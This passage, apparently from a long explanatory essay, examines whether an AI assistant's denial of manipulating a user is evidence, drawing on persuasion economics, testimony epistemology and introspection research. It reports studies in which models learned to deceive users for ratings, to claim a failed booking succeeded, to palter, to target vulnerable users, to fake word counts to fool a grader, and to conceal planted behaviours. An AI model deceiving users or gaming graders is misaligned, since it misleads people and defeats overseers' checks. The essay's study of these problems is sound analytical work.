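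The prosecutor has not changed the judge's beliefs on average. In 60 cases she ends at 50% and in 40 cases at zero, which averages to the 30% she started with. Reasoning by Bayes' rule guarantees this. But her verdict depends only on which side of 50% she is on, and he has arranged for as many cases as possible to fall just on the side he prefers. The investigation doesn't make her verdicts more accurate either. She is right about 70 defendants, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone.

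A recruitment site could do the same with a suitability check. Suppose 30% of offers suit the people who receive them, and users accept an offer if they think it has at least a 50% chance of suiting them. The site has its assistant ask about pay, promotion and training but not about family, so that every suitable offer passes and so do three in seven unsuitable ones. Users who know all this would still accept 60% of offers, whereas they would accept none without the check.

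The actual user is worse off, because nobody has told her how often the check passes a bad offer. If she guesses that it passes one bad offer in ten, a pass raises her confidence that the offer is good from 30% to 81%, when it should raise it only to 50%. The prosecutor can't get more than 60% of defendants convicted, but only because the judge knows how the investigation works. If users keep trusting the check whatever it does, the site faces no such limit and can let every offer pass.

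Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that the prosecutor can't hide a result once he has it. But nothing forces the assistant to report what it finds, so it could run three different checks and tell her only about the one the offer passed.

### Steering that nobody ordered

Unlike the prosecutor, an assistant can learn to steer people without anyone planning it. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from the time of GPT-3, warned that training on naive customer feedback would tend to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, and had other language models play users who rated its replies. After each round, they trained it towards the best-rated conversations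 and away from the worst-rated ones, stopping when the ratings no longer improved.

Harmful behaviour appeared in all four settings within a few rounds. In one, simulated users asked whether to try something risky, such as gambling or skipping their medication. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to go ahead. In another, a booking tool failed and the model learned to say that the booking had gone through, because users gave poor ratings when it admitted the error.

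The researchers then made only some users open to manipulation. In conversations about personal problems, the model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour when just 2% of users rewarded it. It identified those users from their background information and behaved well with the rest. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model. A user who asks friends whether the assistant ever pushed them may therefore get honest, reassuring answers that don't apply to her.

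In one attempted fix, the researchers had another model remove problematic conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, the trained model stopped lying but learned to talk people out of booking instead, with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" The filter didn't detect this kind of steering.

This shows what can happen, but it is little evidence of how often real assistants do it. The users were simulated, and in the advice setting they had a good experience after the harmful choice, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. The conversations also lasted only one or two turns. However, the effect also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

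In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a simulated shop to examine small models that Liang and others had earlier trained for user satisfaction. Shoppers asked for a product with a particular feature. When the models had no information about the feature, they claimed that the product had it 20.9% of the time before the training and 84.5% afterwards. When they had information that the feature was missing, the share rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

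Those claims were unfounded or false, but Liang and colleagues found that the training also increased paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. For example, an assistant might praise a fund's strong past returns without mentioning its high risk. Paltering also became more harmful to users' decisions. The researchers estimated what the model internally represented as true, and concluded that the training left this mostly intact but made the model's statements reflect it less reliably. In other tests, models paltered more when asked to reason step by step before answering. The models are now old, but the result is a reason not to assume that more reasoning makes an answer more candid.

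*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains mathematically one way this happens. Sycophancy here means affirming what the user thinks even when it conflicts with the facts or good judgement. The paper proves that training on preferences increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are more common among the highest-scoring answers the model already gives than among its answers overall. For example, if 40% of an assistant's replies to people with job offers are encouraging, but 60% of the highest-scoring replies are, further training will make encouraging replies more common.

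This has already affected products people use. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) cites OpenAI's rollback of updates that had made its models overly flattering. OpenAI could undo the change because the flattery was obvious. A slight tendency to encourage job moves would be much harder to notice. An assistant with that tendency could truthfully say that nobody had instructed it to steer her. The rest of the origin claim, that nobody trained it to, would be false, and the assistant may have no way to detect that.

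### All advice selects

One objection is that every adviser selects, orders and frames facts. A friend who knows a hundred facts about the new city will mention five and has to put one of them first. Saying "three people left" is no more neutral than saying "five people stayed". If these choices are manipulation, nobody can give advice without manipulating.

That is right about the means, but it doesn't follow that all uses of them are equally fair. One difference is how much an omitted fact matters. *DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) uses information manipulation theory to check answers fact by fact, and gives each fact a weight from 1 to 3, where 3 means that omitting or altering it would materially change the reader's conclusion. An assistant that leaves out the city's bus timetable is summarising, but one that leaves out that the firm can dismiss her at a week's notice is withholding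 something she needs to know.

The overall score is less helpful than the fact-by-fact check because it can stay close to 0, the best score, even when an assistant leaves out the one fact that would have changed the user's mind. Cai and colleagues average over the four expectations, so an assistant that omits a fact completely and breaks no other expectation scores 0.25 out of 1 for that fact. If the fact is one of six with equal weight, the whole answer scores about 0.04.

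The other difference is whether the choice of facts depends on which side they favour. Suppose the assistant picks five of the ten studies at random. About one time in ten, she will still get at least four favourable studies. But she is just as likely to get at least four unfavourable ones, so the errors cancel out across many users, which they wouldn't do if the assistant preferred favourable studies. She can't tell from her own conversation whether the assistant is biased, because an honest summary will sometimes look exactly like a biased one.

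Asking people to judge a single answer doesn't work well either. When Liang and colleagues had people label answers for paltering and similar faults, the labelers' agreement was between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Comparing two answers is easier. Giannouris and colleagues check whether the model changes the order of six facts when it has an institution's goal to serve, so they don't need to know the ideal order. Their method also allows open persuasion, since an assistant can recommend the job and still present the facts as it would have without the goal.

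The comparison can miss bias that comes from training, because the same model produces the neutral answer. If training has taught the assistant to encourage everyone who asks about a job offer, it will do so with or without the recruiter's instruction. The two answers could then match even though both are biased.

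## How much evidence is the denial itself?

An honest assistant and a biased one can give the user the same answer about the job, so she may ask which kind she is talking to. The reply helps her only if the two kinds tend to answer that question differently.

Bayes' rule shows how much evidence the denial provides. Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that 10% of assistants like hers manipulate their users. When users ask, 99% of the manipulative assistants deny it, and so do 98% of the others. Out of 1,000 assistants, 100 are manipulative, and 99 of those deny it. Of the other 900, 882 deny it too. That makes 981 denials, of which 99, or 10.1%, come from manipulative assistants. She started at 10%, so the denial should barely change her estimate.

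Now suppose she has a check that 30% of manipulative assistants and 95% of clean ones pass. Thirty manipulative assistants and 855 clean ones get through, so a pass lowers the probability of manipulation to 3.4%. A fail raises it to 61%. This imperfect check is much better evidence than the denial, as their likelihood ratios show. A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false, and evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves the claim's probability unchanged. For the claim that the assistant is manipulative, a denial has a ratio of 99 to 98, or about 1.01, and a pass has a ratio of 30 to 95, or about 0.32.

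Nobody knows how often manipulative and non-manipulative assistants deny manipulating their users, but there are reasons to expect the two rates to be close. A company that gives its assistant a hidden instruction can also tell it to deny having one. An assistant that picked up a bias in training may deny it in good faith. The denial is probably most informative about the origin of any manipulation, because an assistant can at least read its system prompt. It is least informative about the effect on the user, which no assistant can observe.

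### When costless words carry information

Economists have studied what people can learn from someone who may want to mislead them. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) compares a doctor's framed degree, a celebrity's endorsement and a phone message from an old friend. A doctor who forged the degree would risk a heavy penalty, and the endorsement costs the manufacturer money, but the friend can leave any message for almost nothing. The assistant's denial is like the phone message. If senders of every type choose the same message, which economists call pooling, the receiver learns nothing from it.

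Messages that take nothing to send, known as "cheap talk", can still be informative. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much a better-informed sender will reveal to someone whose interests differ from its own. It finds that the sender reports only which of several ranges the truth falls into.

*Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives a formula for a simple version. Say the job's value to the user is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and she wants her enthusiasm to match it. The assistant knows the value but wants her to be 10 points too enthusiastic. She can't take exact figures from it at face value, because it would inflate them. The most it can credibly tell her is whether the value is above or below 30. She then settles on the middle of the range it reports, which is 15 for "below" and 65 for "above". When the value is exactly 30, the assistant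 wants her at 40, halfway between 15 and 65. It prefers 15 at lower values and 65 at higher ones, so it never gains by misreporting.

The closer the assistant's interests are to hers, the more it can tell her. With a bias of 5 points, it could distinguish three ranges, but with a bias of 25 points or more, it could tell her nothing.

The question about manipulation is harder because manipulative and non-manipulative assistants both want the user to keep trusting them. Wolitzky notes that a message carries no information if sending it has no direct consequences for the sender and the sender always wants the same one of two responses. If some wording earned non-manipulative assistants more trust, manipulative ones would copy it until it no longer did.

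The same assistant might still be believable on other questions. Wolitzky describes a seller with two products and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller profits equally from either, so it has no reason to lie about which is better, and naming the better one raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a recruitment site that earned the same fee from two employers could compare their offers fairly, even though its advice on whether to change jobs at all would be worthless. But if one employer secretly paid more, the comparison could be biased too.

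### What would make a denial worth more

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied senders who can stay silent but can't lie, because the receiver can check whatever they disclose. Suppose four recruitment sites earn nothing, £100, £200 and £300 per accepted offer, and each can publish audited accounts to prove it. If they all stayed silent, users would assume each earned the average, £150, so the two sites that earn less than that would do better to publish. Users would then assume that the silent sites earned £250 on average, so the £200 site would publish too, and users would know that the one still silent earned £300. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, calls this unravelling.

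This reasoning works only if users know that the sites could publish accounts and think the worst of those that don't. If some honest sites couldn't afford an audit, silence would be weaker evidence against a site. Disclosure can also be selective. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) imagines a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model has a lower lifetime cost. The chart may be accurate, but a buyer should ask about the models he has no chart for. Similarly, a site that proved its system prompt contained no paid instruction would establish part of the origin claim, but nothing about the training.

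Most real lies are possible but carry some penalty. In Kartik's model, the penalty rises with the size of the lie, as it might when a random audit can lead to a fine. Almost all senders still exaggerate, and receivers discount what they hear, so a sender who told the truth would look worse than it was. Kartik compares this to analysts at brokerage firms, who tend to overrate shares their firm has helped to sell. Larger penalties bring claims closer to the truth, but some senders of different quality still make the same highest claims. "I am not manipulating you" is close to the highest claim an assistant can make about itself. A more modest statement, such as "I've been told to mention partner employers first", may be more informative.

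If penalties cut the rate of false denials from 99% to 50% in the invented example, a denial would lower the probability of manipulation from 10% to 5.4%. A chatbot has no money to lose, so the penalty would have to fall on the company, which would then have to change what its assistant says. Penalties would work best for the origin claim, because a leaked instruction could prove that denial false, while proving what the assistant was trying to do would be much harder.

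A company could also agree to pay a penalty if its denial proved false. Sobel explains that a firm can show its products are good by offering a warranty, which would cost a maker of bad products more. Similarly, a recruitment site could promise £5,000 to any user it had steered for money. An honest site would expect to pay nothing. If one steered user in twenty found out, the promise would cost a dishonest site an average of £250 per steered user, so it would deter only sites that earned less than that from steering each user.

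Repeated dealings give an adviser a reputation to protect. In a separate paper on credibility, Sobel shows that people who earn trust by giving accurate and useful information can sometimes benefit from exploiting that trust. In *Fool Me Once*, a laboratory experiment by Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020), leaders often stood to gain more than their followers from a joint investment, but passed up some potentially profitable chances to recommend it in order to protect their credibility.

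A company with millions of users has a lot of trust to lose. But its reputation restrains it only if users find out about the manipulation, and most of the bookshop's customers suspected nothing. The company might also benefit from using trust earned through months of good recipe advice to influence a rare, high-stakes decision, such as one about a job offer. The trust a user has built up in a model on one site is also of limited use on another site that gives the same model different instructions.

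An admission would be stronger evidence than a denial, because a clean assistant has little reason to make a false one. Wolitzky similarly argues that a sender who wants to look better than it is can credibly "confess" to being the worst type. Suppose 50 in 10,000 manipulative assistants admit it when asked, and 5 in 10,000 clean ones wrongly say the same. An admission would then raise the probability of manipulation from 10% to 53%. But almost no manipulative assistants would admit it, so the lack of an admission would hardly reassure her.

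Failing to deny manipulation is different from admitting it. In the first example, 1% of manipulative assistants and 2% of clean ones gave no denial, perhaps because some careful ones said they couldn't be sure. The lack of a denial would therefore lower the probability of manipulation to 5.3%. An admission is weaker evidence if she had to press for it, because an assistant trained to please may agree with an accusation just as it agrees with other mistaken beliefs.

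### The assistant as its own witness

She could ask the assistant why she should believe its denial. It might reply that its developer trained it to be honest, that the site forbids manipulation, and that it has already told her about the high rents. But if she doubts the assistant, she has the same reason to doubt what it tells her about its training and the site's rules. If she asked it to defend those statements, she would only get more statements from the same source.

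The user can judge an argument on its merits, whoever makes it, if she can check the premises. She can look up the rents, but not how the developer trained the model. For claims she can't check, she has little to go on except how convincing the assistant sounds.

That tells her less if the assistant argues well, because a manipulative assistant that argues well can be almost as convincing as an honest one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a clumsy assistant persuades 60% of users of its honesty if it is clean and 20% if it is manipulative. If she finds it convincing, the probability of manipulation falls from 10% to 3.6%. A brilliant assistant persuades 95% of users if it is clean and 93% if it is manipulative, so finding it convincing lowers the probability only to 9.8%.

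This would not follow if skill helped honest assistants much more than dishonest ones. True claims may be easier to defend under questioning, particularly if she can check some of them. But participants in the debating experiments were poor judges of accuracy, so there is little reason to rely on that advantage.

The assistant could avoid the circularity of vouching for itself by pointing the user to evidence that someone else controls. She could then judge the denial by that evidence, and the assistant's recommendation would add little. She should still be wary of letting the assistant choose the check, because it could pick one it is sure to pass.

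### Trust as the default, or trust that must be earned

Philosophers disagree about whether people need a reason to believe what others tell them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* traces one view to Thomas Reid, who thought that people may believe a speaker unless they have a reason not to. He argued this because humans naturally tend to tell the truth, to believe others and to have some sense of whom not to trust. His successors argue that if people needed a reason first, young children could hardly learn anything from their parents, and a traveller couldn't rely on a stranger's directions to her hotel.

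On the opposing view, which goes back to David Hume, a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and those reasons can't ultimately rest on what others say. Its supporters worry that default trust would make people gullible. In an example from Jennifer Lackey, aliens drop a notebook that appears to contain a report, in English, that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no evidence against the report, but believing it still seems irrational.

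One objection to Hume's side resembles the user's problem. If she needs Bill to confirm that Alice is truthful, and Carly to confirm that Bill is, she must either keep adding witnesses forever or eventually return to Alice. When the assistant vouches for itself, she returns to the same speaker after one step. Some of Hume's successors avoid this problem by asking only whether a particular speaker is reliable on a particular subject, which a person can often check for herself.

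Neither view was designed for chatbots. Reid's argument depends on a natural human disposition to tell the truth, which training a model to win approval doesn't produce. On the other hand, a user knows much more about chatbots than the finder of the notebook knows about aliens, since she has probably checked many of their answers. But those answers were about things like rents and recipes, and being right about them doesn't show that a chatbot is right about its own aims.

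On both views, the user of the recruitment site shouldn't simply trust the denial. The site's fee is a reason for doubt, so she can't trust the denial by default, and the assistant hasn't earned that trust either. The views differ when someone asks a general assistant with no known sponsor. Default trust seems to allow that person to believe the denial, while the stricter view requires evidence first.

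*Experts* (Goldman 2001) gives an example that narrows the disagreement. Someone sitting in a parked car with their eyes closed hears a man nearby describe the passing traffic. Believing him seems reasonable until they open their eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. Learning that assistants deny manipulation whether or not it is true should undermine the user's reason for believing the denial in much the same way. She may still be right to trust a general assistant, since in the invented example she was already 90% confident that it was clean, but the denial gives her no further reason to trust it. The stranger's directions do give her a reason to believe them, because he has nothing to gain and she will know whether he was right after walking three blocks.

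### Judging an expert from the outside

Goldman asks how a novice can choose between experts who disagree about a subject she can't judge. He considers evidence from their arguments, credentials, interests, track records and agreement with other experts. The user's problem is slightly different because she is judging one speaker's claim about itself, but the same kinds of evidence may help.

Goldman accepts that if one of two experts can answer every objection and the other can't, the first probably knows more. He is warier of quick, fluent replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can sound better informed than they are. An assistant that writes hundreds of words in under a second will nearly always sound well informed.

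She might ask the same question in a new conversation and feel reassured by a second denial. Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, right or wrong, so their agreement adds no evidence. A second opinion is extra evidence only if its source is more likely to agree when the first opinion is true than when it is false. In the invented example, passing a second, independent check would lower the probability of manipulation from 3.4% to 1.1%, while rerunning a check that always gives the same result would leave it at 3.4%.

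Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption. Even so, a fresh copy of the assistant has little chance of catching what the first copy missed or concealed, because it has the same training and system prompt.

A speaker's interests are often easier to find out. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The user can check for a similar interest by finding out how the recruitment site makes money. That wouldn't prove the site had instructed its assistant to steer her, but it would be better evidence about origin than the denial.

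Track records may be the best evidence, according to Goldman. Most people can't assess an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse beforehand, but anyone can look up on the day and see whether it was right. The assistant's claims about rents become just as easy to check when she looks for a flat, but its denial never does, however the job turns out. A long record of accurate answers can therefore show that the assistant knows a great deal about cities and employers, but that knowledge would also help it steer her.

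Credentials are only as good as the examination behind them, which for an assistant is an audit. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* doubts that the whole approach reliably leaves novices with better-justified judgements. Goldman is less pessimistic and thinks a novice's position is often daunting but not always hopeless.

### Does a false denial lower people's guard?

A denial can be poor evidence and still influence the person who hears it. No published experiment appears to test whether an AI system's false denial of persuasive intent makes people easier to persuade, though one may exist. The closest studies test warnings and true disclosures. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, people who knew a chatbot was meant to persuade them made more counterarguments. A denial people believed might have the opposite effect, but the study doesn't test that.

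Most users may also assume the system has good intentions already, in which case a denial adds less. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, participants who were not warned about a manipulative AI agent rated its good intentions at 5.02 on average, compared with 3.51 among those who were warned. A denial might matter more to someone suspicious enough to ask, or it might backfire by keeping her attention on manipulation.

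Both groups in that study also had less trust in AI in general after the researchers revealed the manipulation. Exposing one assistant's false denial could therefore reduce trust in honest assistants as well.

Researchers could test this directly by giving people a chatbot with a hidden instruction to steer them and having everyone ask whether it was doing so. They would randomly assign the chatbot to deny it, decline to answer or admit it, then compare what people chose and how suspicious they were. They would also need a chatbot without the hidden instruction that gave the same denial, to see whether people trusted the true denial more than the false one.

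## Can a system that tries to be honest know whether it is influencing you?

People lie when they say something they believe to be false. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is to deny something stated in the text it is working from. If the recruitment site instructs its assistant to favour partner employers, and the assistant tells the user it has no such instruction, it is lying in that sense. But an assistant could also deny steering the user because it has no way of finding out that it does. Training it never to lie wouldn't prevent that mistake.

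### What the assistant has to go on

The assistant can't tell by introspection whether the conversation changed the user's mind, because that is a fact about her. It can only guess from her messages, as a friend reading them could.

The assistant can answer part of the origin question, because it can read its system prompt. It has no similar record of its training. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, but doesn't leave a list of which answers were rewarded. When a model describes its training, it may be repeating what its developer taught it to say or what people have written about AI models in general.

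Still, models can sometimes describe what training has done to them. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code and found that the models then called their own code insecure. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) describes a more indirect test. The researchers told models that harmless agents always answer in French and harmful agents in German, swapped the languages in other trials, and recorded which language each model used. Models that training had made harmful showed some awareness of it, and their self-assessments shifted again after further training improved their behavior.

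A preference can also guide a model's choices long before the model can report it. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained a model to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters with hidden preferences. Gregor Samsa, for example, might care a lot about how noisy a washing machine is and little about its price. The model learned only which of two machines he would pick. Early in training, the preferences implied by its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the hidden ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. But when the model was asked to state the preferences, its answers had a correlation of only 0.25 with those implied by its choices. After three times as much training, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

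So for a long time, the model acted on preferences it couldn't describe, although nobody had trained it to hide them. Some smaller models did worse, tending to report the opposite of what they chose. An assistant that learned from users' ratings to encourage job moves could likewise be acting on a preference it can't describe.

To check the method claim, the assistant can at least reread the conversation. It might notice that it spent four sentences on the training and half a sentence on the notice period, but the user can notice that too. Neither can tell from the text why the answer gave more space to the training, because that depends, like the aim claim, on what happened inside the model as it wrote.

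### Planting a thought and asking about it

Models have learned from many descriptions of people examining their own thoughts, so they can produce a convincing one without examining anything. To tell whether a model is really examining its own thoughts, researchers need to know what is happening inside it when they ask. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, made this possible by planting concepts in Claude models.

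As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations, which represent what it has computed so far. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, recorded the activations when a model read "Tell me about" followed by a word such as "dust". He subtracted the average for other words, which left a pattern that stood mainly for dust. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its network, asked whether it detected one, and added the pattern to its activations while it answered. He counted a trial as a success only if the model said yes, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the word, because a model that had already mentioned the word could have inferred the concept from its own answer.

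Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with the best layer and strength of injection. It made no false claims in 100 trials where Lindsey injected nothing. The injections also didn't make it more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't explain its successes.

In one failure, Lindsey injected the concept of the ocean and the model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept had shaped the sentence that followed the denial. An assistant could likewise deny favouring the move and then mention how exciting a new city can be.

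At these rates, an admission is strong evidence of an injection, but a denial is only weak evidence against one. Suppose researchers inject a concept in 10% of trials and count every failure to report it as a denial. In 1,000 trials, the model denies 80 of the 100 injections, and also denies an injection in the 900 trials without one. After a denial, the probability of an injection is therefore 80 in 980, or 8.2%, only slightly below the original 10%. Denials would probably be even weaker evidence in ordinary use, because Lindsey had told the model what to look for. When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it was aware of the injection.

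Another of Lindsey's experiments is more directly about aims. He inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model answered that the word was an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into its internal state at an earlier point, it answered that it had intended the word. The model's answer therefore seems to depend on its earlier internal state, not just on the text. It also means that a model can sincerely claim an intention that somebody else planted.

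Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, looked for the parts of a model that produce such reports. They marked ten words or word fragments in a prompt, injected a concept at one of them or nowhere, and asked the model to name the place or answer "none". Averaged across different sets of labels, three open models found the right place in 44% to 66% of trials, compared with 10% for guessing. These rates overstate how well the models locate concepts in general, because the researchers had first selected the concepts that each model located best.

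When the labels were digits in order, a Llama model wrongly reported an injection in 30% of the trials without one. Shuffling the digits raised this false-alarm rate to 87%. Lindsey's record of no false alarms may therefore be weak evidence about other models or other ways of asking.

Zou and colleagues traced the reports to two groups of attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. "Gate" heads influence whether the model reports any change, and "router" heads help select the location it names. When the researchers reset the gate heads to their values from a run without an injection, the model tended to answer "none" even if the router heads still carried the location. A model can therefore contain information about its internal state and still fail to report it.

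Some critics think these models merely detect that something is out of the ordinary. Zou and colleagues reply that this can still be introspection, provided the report depends on the internal change in the right way. Either way, the worry for the user remains. A model that detects only departures from normal could detect a planted concept, but it would miss a habit of encouragement picked up in training, because that habit is part of how the model normally works.

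Asking a model about its state can also change that state. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) followed eight open models through 800 conversations and repeatedly asked them to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were. They also estimated each state from the model's activations with a probe, a formula fitted to examples of the model acting, for example, happy or sad. Even among the cases with a significant positive link between the probe's reading and the rating, a reading taken before the question explained only 2.0% of the variation in ratings. A reading taken as the model began its answer explained 13.6%.

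The rating question moved the probe's reading a median of 3.1 standard deviations from its value after the user's ordinary next message. A question about the length of the last reply moved it by the same amount, so mentioning feelings didn't cause the shift. Larger models did no better, although the largest had only 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Martorell and Bianchi studied moods rather than aims, but the user's question has the same weakness. She wants to know what was influencing the assistant when it wrote its advice. By the time she asks, it is processing a new message, and its answer may reflect the state her question put it in.

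### Does a model know itself better than other models do?

Even an accurate self-report may not come from introspection. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger to illustrate what introspection is. A person can know she is hungry without observing her own behavior, while everyone else has to infer it from her expression or what she says. The paper also describes a model that tries to report its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. A different model that reads the same text can infer the temperature just as accurately, so the self-report doesn't seem to use any private information.

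Researchers can test whether a model has private information about itself by comparing how well it and a second model predict its behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict its own replies, and trained a second model on the same facts about the first. For example, they asked what the second letter of the first model's answer would be if it were given a list of animals to continue. Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. With the roles swapped, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time.

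Binder and colleagues then trained GPT-4o further to change its behaviour, without telling it how its predictions of that behaviour should change. Afterwards, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, pointed out that Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so one might predict the other badly even if neither could introspect. They compared 21 open models, including near-twins that differed only in their random starting point. They measured which of two sentences each model found more probable, then asked it which was better English. If a model could introspect, its answers should have matched its own probabilities better than those of a near-twin. They found no such advantage, either in this test or in a similar one with single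 words. The more similar two models were, the better one's answers matched the other's probabilities.

Both findings could be right, because Binder and colleagues had to train their models before any advantage appeared, and Song and colleagues tested models without that training. Differences between models don't easily explain why GPT-4o's predictions followed its changed behaviour. But Binder and colleagues asked mostly about very short text. For some properties of longer text, such as the sentiment of a film review, their models did no better than guessing the most common answer, and advice about a job offer is more like a film review than like the very short text.

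They also tested whether models could predict if a model would change its answer when someone asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%, so Llama had no advantage in predicting this about itself.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested 12 models, including recent leading ones, on nine evaluations of behaviours such as sycophancy, demographic bias and lying under pressure. They asked each model how often it would behave a certain way in different situations, then compared its answers with what it did. The average correlation between predicted and actual behaviour was 0.04 when the models had only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when they could see the exact test questions.

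That improvement had little to do with self-knowledge. Asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave a correlation of 0.28, and other models' answers about themselves correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.35. The leading models had a better idea of how AI assistants generally behave, but not of how their own behaviour differed from that of other assistants.

Asking models about "you" rather than about AI agents in general did lower the rates they gave for harmful behaviours, by about 15 percentage points. None of the nine evaluations measured steering through a fair-sounding choice of facts, so the gap may be different for that behaviour. But if the same bias applies, both manipulative and non-manipulative assistants would be more likely to deny manipulation.

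### The reasoning a model writes down

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some products show users part of this chain of thought. This reasoning is a self-report and may leave out things that affect the answer, though it can seem more trustworthy than a denial because the model writes it before anyone has accused it of anything.

In early experiments on this, researchers asked a model a question with and without a planted hint at one answer, such as a remark that an expert favoured it. If the hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Miles Turpin and colleagues reported in 2023 that a model's explanation can misstate what caused its answer. Zou and colleagues cite this as a reason to examine a model's components instead of trusting its explanation. The passers-by in the stocking study also didn't mention position when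 they explained their choices.

Researchers know where to look for a hint they planted. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated method that searches for influences that nobody planted and that never appear in the model's stated reasons. In one case, across 2,500 inputs, a model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. A bias of that size changes about one decision in 27, so someone reading a few conversations would be unlikely to suspect it. The method requires only the model's inputs and outputs, but in large numbers.

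Newer models don't necessarily make this easier. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, meaning that observers are less able to detect misbehaviour from evidence such as its chain of thought.

An incomplete chain of thought can also mislead the model itself. If the user asks why the model recommended the move, it can draw on the text in the conversation, perhaps including its earlier reasoning. If that text mentions only the salary and the training, the model may well give those as its reasons, and its denial would then be consistent with everything it could read.

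### Training models to own up

If models report poorly on themselves by default, developers can try training them to report more accurately. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes one method, which the company tested on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a confession, in which it lists the instructions and goals the answer should have met and reports whether the answer met them. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting a fault doesn't reduce the reward for the main answer.

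In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote false word counts after its sentences to trick the grader, then admitted in its confession that it hadn't met the requirement. In another test, OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader for both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to cheat on its answers but became more honest in its confessions, apparently because admitting the cheating was an easy way to earn the confession reward.

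Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That appears to be a share of all cases, so the share of violations it failed to confess would be higher. If it broke instructions half the time, it failed to confess 8.8% of its violations. OpenAI attributes almost all of these failures to genuine confusion, such as the model not realising it had made a mistake. This is encouraging evidence that the model seldom lies, but honesty training does not remove sincere errors.

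In a confession, the model also reports whether it followed its instructions, not whether it is influencing the user. An assistant that steers her on the site's orders has followed its instructions. An honest list of those instructions would reveal the order, but the list is requested through a system message, so the site would normally make the request and could keep the answer from her. If the steering came from training, there might be no instruction to list. The model could confess to falling short of balanced advice, but only if it recognised that it had.

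In a discussion of *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* on the online forum LessWrong, one participant accepts that the training can bring out admissions a person would have missed, as long as models are bad at predicting which false statements they can get away with. But the participant objects that if a more capable system says "this is fine" about an answer nobody can evaluate, checking that statement is as hard as checking the answer. A statement that the career advice was balanced is therefore harder to check than a confession that the letter has the wrong word counts.

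Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained models to describe their general habits rather than the faults in a single answer. They made hundreds of variants of one model and planted a behaviour in each, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they could attach to any variant, to make that variant describe its own behaviour. Across three sizes of Qwen model, variants without the adapter described their planted behaviour less than 10% of the time at every size. With the adapter, the rate increased with model size, from 37.7% for the smallest to 77.3% for the largest.

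The main test used 56 models. Other researchers had planted one of 14 worrying behaviours in each model and trained it not to admit the behaviour. An AI investigator using the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% using the next-best tool. The investigator had ten guesses for each model, so these rates don't measure how often a user who asked once would get a straight answer.

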